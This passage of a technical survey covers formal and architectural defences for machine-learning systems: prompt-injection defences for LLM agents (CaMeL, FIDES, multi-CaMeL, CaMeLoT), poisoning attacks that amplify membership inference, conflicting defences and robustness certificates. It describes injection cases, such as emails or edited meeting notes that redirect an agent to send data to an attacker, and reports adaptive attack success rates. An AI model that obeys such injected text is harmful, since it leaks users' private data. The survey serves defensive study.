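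This only works if the function determines a single result. Real servers round, so the specification has to define how they round. If it allowed any result within a small error of the exact one, a server could meet it even if another user's data affected which of the allowed results the bank gets. The team would then have to prove isolation separately.

The project started recently, and Donaldson reports plans rather than results. He expects AI to write much of the proof, which would otherwise take enormous effort. Researchers needed about 165,000 lines of proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a conventional proof checker rejects any invalid step. Donaldson also wants to protect servers against denial-of-service attacks, but a function that defines the next token sets no time limit for producing it. Proving that a server keeps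 responding, or that its response times reveal nothing, would require further specifications.

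## Untrusted text given to a language-model agent

A server that isolates its users perfectly can still return a harmful answer if the bank's own request contains an attacker's text. This matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools, such as programs that read a mailbox or send an email. The model requests a tool call, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

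An agent asked only to summarise an inbox may obey a sentence in an email that tells it to forward the latest messages to an outside address. This is prompt injection, called indirect when the instructions arrive in an email, web page or document. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, attributes the problem to agents joining the user's request and untrusted text into one sequence of tokens. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that sequence and ignore them in another.

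### Two properties instead of a ball

Local robustness doesn't fit this setting because it allows only small changes to a normal input. An attacker who writes an email controls all of it and doesn't have to make it resemble an original, so the perturbation set has to contain every possible text. We also can't require the output to stay the same, since a summary should change when the email does.

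The properties that researchers use instead concern the agent's actions and the user's private data. Let q be the user's request, u the untrusted text and s the private data. Let A(q, u) be the list of tools that the agent calls, and O(q, s) everything that an unauthorised person can observe. The strictest versions are

for all u and u′: A(q, u) = A(q, u′)

for all s and s′: O(q, s) = O(q, s′).

Two security properties of a language-model agent are forms of noninterference: the attacker's text must not affect the agent's actions, and private data must not affect what the attacker sees.

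Useful agents break both rules. A user may ask an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting, which the agent can't do unless the emails affect its actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) explains that enforcing the second rule would essentially mean banning every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent has read anything private. For example, an agent that had opened a salary file could no longer search the web.

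Designers therefore allow exceptions. Letting private data out on purpose is called declassification, and *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes it as a way to make exceptions to noninterference explicit and auditable. Letting untrusted data influence an action is called endorsement. The weaker rules that result are roughly these:

- The agent follows a plan that depends only on trusted information. Untrusted text may select one of the plan's existing branches but can't add a new one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this control-flow integrity.
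- If a tool call sends a value to some recipients, each of them must be allowed to read that value.

Noninterference is defined by comparing two runs, but a program can enforce these rules during a single run if it records where each value came from and who may read it.

### Filters and trained resistance

Many defences either filter incoming text for suspicious instructions or train the model to ignore them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that such defences fail against attackers who adapt to them.

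These defenses can still reduce successful attacks, but they don't guarantee a limit on the success rate of an attacker who keeps trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. In coding tasks, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

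### One request in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, assumes that untrusted text can manipulate a model and limits the consequences. It builds on a design from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which a privileged model plans the work but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools.

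Suppose a bank employee writes: "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting. Its name and his address are in the meeting notes." CaMeL handles this request in four steps.

**1. Plan.** The privileged model sees the request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. Simplified, it might be:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
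address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The model hasn't seen the notes, so nothing in them can add a sixth line.

**2. Read.** An interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the second and third lines, it passes the notes to the quarantined model and stores the answers in variables. The privileged model doesn't receive those answers.

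**3. Label.** The interpreter attaches two labels to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, one records the value's sources and the other its permitted readers. In this example the labels could be:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | A file that several people can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
| doc_name | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
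| address | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| document | The bank's drive, selected by doc_name | Bob and the employee |

**4. Check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that allows or denies the call. Suppose the policy for send_email requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment. If the notes contain Bob's real address, the email goes out.

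Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to give a false address for Bob. The quarantined model returns the false address, and the program's five lines stay the same. Willison's original design would have sent the document to the attacker. Under CaMeL's policy, the recipient isn't a permitted reader, so the interpreter blocks the call or prompts the employee to approve it.

The attacker could instead change the document's name to that of another file Bob is allowed to read. The policy would then allow the email, and Bob would get the wrong file. Nobody would receive data they weren't allowed to see, but the agent would not have done what the employee asked.

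### How FIDES differs

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, also separates planning from reading and labels its data. But its planner chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. After each call, the software hides any untrusted results in variables, which the planner can pass to other tools by name without reading the contents.

When FIDES combines two values, only readers allowed to see both may see the result. If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one file, and Bob, Cem and Dana may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a text based on both. The result also carries the sources of both values, so a single untrusted source makes it untrusted.

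One FIDES policy for sending messages allows content from an untrusted source but requires a trusted recipient. Under that policy, FIDES would block the use of the address from the meeting notes even if it were correct. The employee would have to type the address in or get it from a trusted directory.

FIDES can also let a small amount of untrusted information reach the planner. For the calendar request, the planner asks the quarantined model whether any email proposes a meeting and restricts the answer to yes or no. This one-bit answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to act on it. The exception has to be limited, though, because 14 yes-or-no answers can convey a four-digit PIN.

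Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality guarantee called explicit secrecy. It prevents an agent from copying private data into a public message, but not from revealing data through its choice of actions. If an agent emails only applicants whose income is below 20,000 euros, anyone who sees that an email went out learns something about the applicant's income. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises this gap and proves full noninterference for every agent written in its own small programming language.

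### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, in which simulated agents handle office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent defended by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The defended agent used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended one.

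Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The middle column is for an ordinary agent whose software tracks labels and enforces policies but doesn't hide anything from the planner.

| Environment | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
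| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

A total of 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. With policies, none succeeded against either of the other agents, but 21 succeeded against FIDES without policies. The policies therefore provide the security, and the hidden variables let the agent get more done.

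With the stronger o1 model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES with o1 completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, but that comparison was run without the policies, so it doesn't measure how much the guarantee reduces task completion.

The zero should also be read with the labelling method in mind. AgentDojo doesn't specify which data are untrusted, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company couldn't label its data this way because it doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

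### Tests by other researchers

Nikolaou and colleagues reran AgentDojo without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks, or 51%. They don't report a run without any defence, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall from 77% is due to the weaker model. At least 22 of the failures came from plans that didn't do what the user had asked.

A larger problem is that the benchmark, AgentDojo, suits CaMeL. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change. These tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's page telling the visitor to log in first. CaMeL performed far worse on them, which they attribute to its heavy reliance on the initial plan.

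FIDES can choose its next step after each result, but it has a similar trade-off. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the planner has read the file, the policies block most banking actions. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks succeed most often when the user leaves the choice of action to the text, so a defence also matters most for these requests.

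We have less evidence about attackers who adapt to defences of this kind. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. On a small open model, Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get past it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The work hasn't been peer-reviewed, and they warn that this was a single, fairly weak attack. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent was the only one of five defences that had stopped nearly all standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini and still worked against adaptive attacks.

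### Several agents working together

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a system can be insecure even if CaMeL protects every agent in it. They connected three agents: one queried a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator instructed the other two. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack.

The attacker put an instruction in the database. The orchestrator's planning model never received it, because CaMeL kept the summary containing it in a variable. But the orchestrator's program pasted the variable's contents into its request to the messaging agent, which treats the orchestrator's messages as trusted requests from its user. The messaging agent's planning model received the attacker's instruction and added a line that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

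The researchers had configured CaMeL without data policies, so the experiment tested only control-flow integrity. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On their benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's standard attacks rarely exploit this weakness, as is clear from the 0.2% rate, but an attacker who knows about it could target it directly.

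### Proofs before the agent runs

CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs, so it may find a violation only after most of the work is done. The system that Nikolaou and colleagues built, CaMeLoT, examines the program first. It turns the program into a diagram of states and possible steps, and a model checker, a tool that examines every path through such a diagram, looks for violations. The formula

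AG(call_send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)

means that in every state on every path, if the program sends an email, the recipient comes from a trusted source. The meeting-notes program violates this rule, because the address comes from the quarantined model. CaMeLoT would return the offending path to the planning model and ask for a new program.

As a precaution, the method treats a value as untrusted if its source is unclear before the run, and it allows for any number of repetitions of a loop, so it can reject safe programs. It could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. The other six depend on facts available only during the run, such as who currently has access to a file.

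CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, such as an agent resolving or escalating a security ticket it opened. CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time and can't naturally express this. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty programs to test such rules. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, as they had expected.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a different replacement for noninterference. It compares the real agent with a hypothetical one that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if the hypothetical agent also has every leak that the real one has. This definition permits disclosures that are part of the task, without requiring a release policy for each task.

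Dongol uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that one rule makes any plan secure in this sense. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could misuse. The proof assumes that each injection causes only one tool call and that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model follows an injected instruction. An agent under this rule could read the meeting notes but presumably couldn't send the email afterwards.

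### What the guarantee leaves out

None of these systems guarantees that a summary is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary. A loan applicant could similarly get the model to leave out a large debt, and the employee who reads the summary might then approve the loan, even though the agent took only permitted actions. CaMeL's stated goals exclude such attacks. FIDES can also require a message's content to be trusted, but then the agent can't send anyone a summary of an outside email.

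The guarantee also depends on correct policies and labels. Someone has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date, and the software will enforce that policy even if it is bad. If the bank's policy treats every address in its customer database as trusted, an attacker can get a trusted address by becoming a customer. Labels can also be wrong from the start, for instance when an employee pastes a stranger's text into a request and the system treats all of it as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues say that a deployed version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so one forgotten label can create a vulnerability.

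Private data can also leak through a program's behaviour. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks, one using error messages that an attacker can trigger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that strong guarantees about information flow are difficult in Python because the language uses errors to control program execution.

When a policy doesn't determine whether an action is allowed, CaMeL prompts the user to decide. In the meeting-notes example, the employee might be asked to approve sending the document to an unfamiliar address that supposedly belongs to Bob. Willison warns that people who get many such requests start to approve all of them. Stricter policies can make this worse because they produce more requests. The employee may also have no better source for Bob's address than the notes that the attacker edited.

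## Attacks that start at one stage and take effect at another

An attacker may add false records to the bank's archive to find out whether a particular person borrowed from the bank, rather than to change which applications the loan model approves. The false records can make the finished model reveal this information. The attack starts as poisoning during data collection and ends as a leak after deployment, so a guarantee that covers only one kind of damage may not rule it out.

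### Poison that exposes other people's records

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) adds a step to the membership inference game. Before the referee trains the model, the attacker may add a set of records P to the training data. The attacker then queries the trained model and guesses whether a known target record z was in the training data.

Adding many correct copies of z doesn't help the attacker, because the model then memorises z whether or not the bank's own data contained it. The attacker needs poisoned examples that make the model's behaviour depend as much as possible on whether the bank's data contained z.

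This can work against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the majority label of the k most similar training records. Let k be 5, and suppose z is an application labelled "approve". The attacker adds two copies of z labelled "approve", two labelled "refuse", and a slightly altered copy labelled "refuse". If the archive already contained z, the five nearest records are exact copies, and "approve" wins by three to two. If it didn't, the altered copy is the fifth nearest record, and "refuse" wins by three to two. The attacker can therefore find out whether the archive contained z by submitting z as a single query, provided that no other record is as similar to z as the altered copy.

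Neural networks have no such perfect tie-breaker, so Tramèr and colleagues added several copies of the target, all with the same wrong label. This makes the correctly labelled original an outlier with a large influence on the model. For one photograph of a ship, the unpoisoned models' confidence in the right label was at least 99.98%, whether or not they were trained on it. With 16 mislabelled copies, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models trained on the original and at most 2.4% for the others.

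| What the attacker wants to learn | Poison for one target | Measure | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a CIFAR-10 photograph was in the training data | 8 images, 0.03% of the training set | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 7% | 59% |
| A person's gender in a demographic dataset | 16 records, 0.07% | Women identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 1% | 30% |
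| A six-digit secret in a language model's training text | 64 passages, 0.3% | Median number of guesses | 9,018 | 230 |

Some of these gains depend on more than a small amount of poison. In the gender test, the 1% figure comes from an older attack that was also weaker in other ways. In the language-model test, the attacker could also choose the text just before the secret. In the CIFAR-10 test, the researchers attacked 250 photographs at once, so the runs with eight copies of each contained 2,000 poisoned images. They got similar results with 50 targets, and untargeted photographs leaked no more than before.

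The attack is most effective on records that were previously safe. Four mislabelled copies raised the success rate from 0.1% to 43% for the 5% of photographs that were hardest to recognise as members. An ordinary borrower can therefore become as exposed as someone with an unusual record.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested an attacker who supplies half the training data and gives every record the same label. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the share of the other party's records that the attacker could identify rose from 9% to 16%. This is a problem for secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that would let two hospitals train a model together without showing each other their patients' records. The method hides everything except the finished model, but a hospital that follows the protocol can still choose data that make the model leak more about the other hospital's records.

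*What Really is a Member?* (2025) instead uses poisoning to discredit membership inference. If this works in practice, a positive membership inference result would be weaker evidence that a developer trained on someone's data, at least when other people could have tampered with the training set.

### Why an accuracy guarantee misses the leak

With up to 4,000 mislabelled images in the training set, the CIFAR-10 models' test accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%. A certificate that poisoning can't lower accuracy by more than five percentage points could be true of these models, but it wouldn't cover the leak.

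An accuracy guarantee against poisoning concerns how much accuracy falls between M(D), the model trained on clean data D, and M(D ∪ P), the model trained with poison P added. The success of a membership inference attack depends on the difference between M(D ∪ P) and M(D ∪ P ∪ {z}), where z is the target's record and both models are trained on the same poison. Certifying the prediction on z would be more useful, since the attack often changes that prediction. But developers usually certify predictions on test examples, and even if the predicted class for z stays the same, the confidence score may reveal whether z was in the training data.

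Differential privacy covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including pairs in which both datasets contain the attacker's added records P. The bound TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ therefore holds whatever the attacker adds, including copies of the target. With ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify at most about 0.74% of members. Identifying 59% of members at the same false-positive rate would require an ε of at least 6.4.

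Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about the population, and Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work that used poisoning to infer such facts. They also tested a simpler but less reliable defense, which limits how much any example can add to the training loss. A moderate limit weakened the targeted attack but had no effect on the attacker who controlled half the data.

### Defences that interfere with one another

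A developer worried about poisoning, leaks and evasion would like to use a defence against each. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a system to test such combinations. They started with 35 published defences, but many had no public code or no longer ran, and only 11 went into the common pipeline. They tested more than 700 combinations of these on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

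The study grades changes in each defence's performance instead of reporting exact sizes. A change below 2% counts as negligible, one between 2% and 5% as moderate, and anything larger as severe. Two defences conflict if combining them worsens accuracy or either defence's own measure by 2% or more. Of 15 pairs that other researchers had already studied, 8 conflicted. Five of the eight involved adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it.

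Moving a defence to another stage sometimes removed the conflict:

| Conflicting pair | Change of stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and backdoor removal after training | Remove outliers before training instead | Both measures improved by more than 5% |
| Adversarial training and fingerprinting, which identifies stolen copies of a model | Add the protection against evasion after training | No significant change |
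| A watermark in the training data and backdoor removal after training | Remove outliers before training instead | No significant change |

The watermark, which lets owners prove that a model is theirs, probably conflicted with backdoor removal because it was itself a backdoor, deliberately added with the BadNets method, and the removal tool may have removed it too. When the pipeline included both an outlier filter before training and backdoor removal afterwards, running the filter before adding the watermark made the watermark more than 5% easier to detect, presumably because the filter could no longer discard the marked images. This order also made outlier detection moderately worse.

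More than 95% of the combinations that included a defence applied before or during training showed some interference, but that count includes improvements. The results also come from one dataset, one architecture and mostly fixed settings. Private training used ε = 50, which makes the formal guarantee practically empty, since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹. Sharma and colleagues assume that the combined defences stop any new attacks that combined threats create. Poisoning that increases leakage is a combined threat, and a guarantee with ε = 50 doesn't rule it out.

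A formal guarantee can also fail without any visible change in these measures. Landseer found no conflict between an outlier filter and private training. But one borrower's record can affect which other records the filter discards, so two archives that differ in one record may differ in several after filtering. The ε computed for the training step covers a difference of only one record, so the privacy analysis has to include the filter.

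### One property for training data and inputs

A backdoor attacker alters the training data and later the input. The matching property is

for every D′ in T(D) and every x′ in T(x): f(x′, M(D′)) = f(x, M(D)).

Separate guarantees against poisoning and evasion don't imply a guarantee against both together. In the two-step training run from the section on certified training, an attacker who can move one label by up to 0.5 can raise the prediction at x = 2 to at most 1.05. An attacker who leaves the labels unchanged and moves x by up to 0.1 can raise it to at most 0.4375 × 2.1, or about 0.92. A bound of 1.08 therefore holds against either attack alone, but an attacker who does both can exceed it by reaching 0.525 × 2.1, or about 1.10.

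Sosnin and colleagues' exact method can express the joint property because it puts the training run and the test into the same optimisation problem. In this example, x becomes another unknown with |x − 2| ≤ 0.1, and the solver maximises w₂x instead of 2w₂. The experiments described earlier altered only the training data, and adding unknowns would make these already slow problems even harder to solve. The interval method FullCert also covers both kinds of change, but with looser bounds. Lorenz and colleagues point to probabilistic methods that train many models on random samples of the data and cover backdoors with triggers.

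### Barrier certificates

Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, borrow an idea from control theory, where engineers prove that a machine never enters a dangerous state. They treat the parameters θ as the state and each training step as a movement. A state is unsafe if the model's test accuracy is more than a chosen amount α below that of a cleanly trained model. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every θ so that

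1. B(θ) ≤ 0 for every possible starting point,
2. B(θ) > 0 for every unsafe θ,
3. if B(θ) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 after the next training step, whatever permitted poison that step uses.

Training starts where B is at most 0 and can never leave that region, so it can't reach an unsafe state.

In the two-step example, each step replaces w with a value of at most 0.75w + 0.3. Suppose any w above 1.2 is unsafe, and let B(w) = w − 1.2. Training starts at w = 0, where B is negative. If w is at most 1.2, the next value is at most 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the third condition holds too. This proves that w stays at or below 1.2 for any number of steps, whereas Abstract Gradient Training's intervals keep widening.

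Nobody can write such a function by hand for a real network. Taheri and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to serve as B, using 2,000 to 4,000 poisoned training runs, and test it on 600 to 1,800 new ones. If no new run violates the conditions, they can bound the probability of a violation. For example, if more than about 0.5% of runs violated the conditions, the chance that 1,800 random runs would all pass is only about 0.01%.

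The table shows budgets for changes to training images, with pixel values presumably scaled to [0, 1]. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. All results have a stated confidence of 99.99%.

| Dataset | Attack used for the samples | Images altered | Certified change per image | Accuracy kept | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient-based | 100% | 0.13 (ℓ∞) | 90% | 0.5% |
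| SVHN | Gradient-based | 90% | 0.92 (ℓ2) | 75% | 1.3% |
| SVHN | Backdoor | 10% | 0.23 (ℓ∞) | 80% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bullseye Polytope | 20% | 0.52 (ℓ2) | 70% | 1.5% |

These budgets are much larger than those of the interval methods, but the guarantee is of a different kind. The violation probability applies to poisoned runs drawn in the same way as the samples, whereas a real attacker can search for the worst case. Taheri and colleagues describe the method as independent of the attack, which is true of the mathematical definition but not of the sampled test. The samples also contain only starting and final parameters, so the test doesn't check the third condition, which applies to the values in between.

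For the same reason, their comparison with RAB, a defence based on randomised smoothing, is hard to interpret. On MNIST with a backdoor attack, they certify a change of 0.15 at 80% accuracy, compared with RAB's 0.10, but RAB's certificate, unlike theirs, isn't limited to sampled attacks.

The framework also covers test-time attacks, but it sets one budget to zero while certifying the other, so it doesn't establish the joint property. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, ICML 2026) extends the approach to training with random choices and reports experiments on the same three datasets.

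### A chain of guarantees

Another way to cover the whole lifecycle is to certify each stage separately and use each result as an assumption in the next proof:

| Stage | What the check needs | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Genuine hashes and a limit on bad records in the reviewed data | The attacker altered at most n samples |
| Training | Sound cryptography or trusted hardware | The supplier ran M with the recorded data, settings and random choices |
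| Poisoning certificate | At most n altered samples, and the run just described | The parameters lie in a certified set Θ |
| Robustness check | Parameters in Θ | Every model in Θ gives an acceptable answer on every x′ in T(x) |
| Deployment | The intended file, hardware and order of operations | The running program computes the function that the verifier checked |

Some of these links fit together well. A proof of training that includes the random choices supplies the fixed starting parameters and data order that the poisoning certificate assumes. Others need adjustment, because most training proofs cover fixed-point arithmetic while Abstract Gradient Training reasons about real numbers. Probabilities also have to refer to the same kind of event before they can be added. If two links each fail with a probability of at most 0.1% against any attacker, the pair fails with a probability of at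 most 0.2%. A barrier certificate's 0.5% failure probability can't be added to that total, because it describes sampled attacks rather than any attacker.

If the bank has the model's parameters, it can check the model's robustness directly, however the supplier trained it. It needs the earlier links in the chain if the supplier keeps the parameters secret, or if the property refers to the model that clean data would have produced.

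Suppose the supplier in the two-step example keeps w secret and promises that the prediction near x = 2 never exceeds 1.15. The supplier assumes that at most one label in the reviewed data will change. The certified set is then [0.35, 0.525], the input is at most 2.1, and the highest possible prediction is about 1.10, so the promise holds under this assumption.

Suppose a dishonest annotator raises both labels by 0.5 after the review. Training then gives w = 0.569, which is outside the certified set, and the prediction can reach 1.19. The proof of training is still valid, because the supplier ran the right procedure on the data it committed to. The robustness check is still correct for every w in the certified set, and the deployed program still computes wx. The promise is false only because the annotator changed two labels instead of one.
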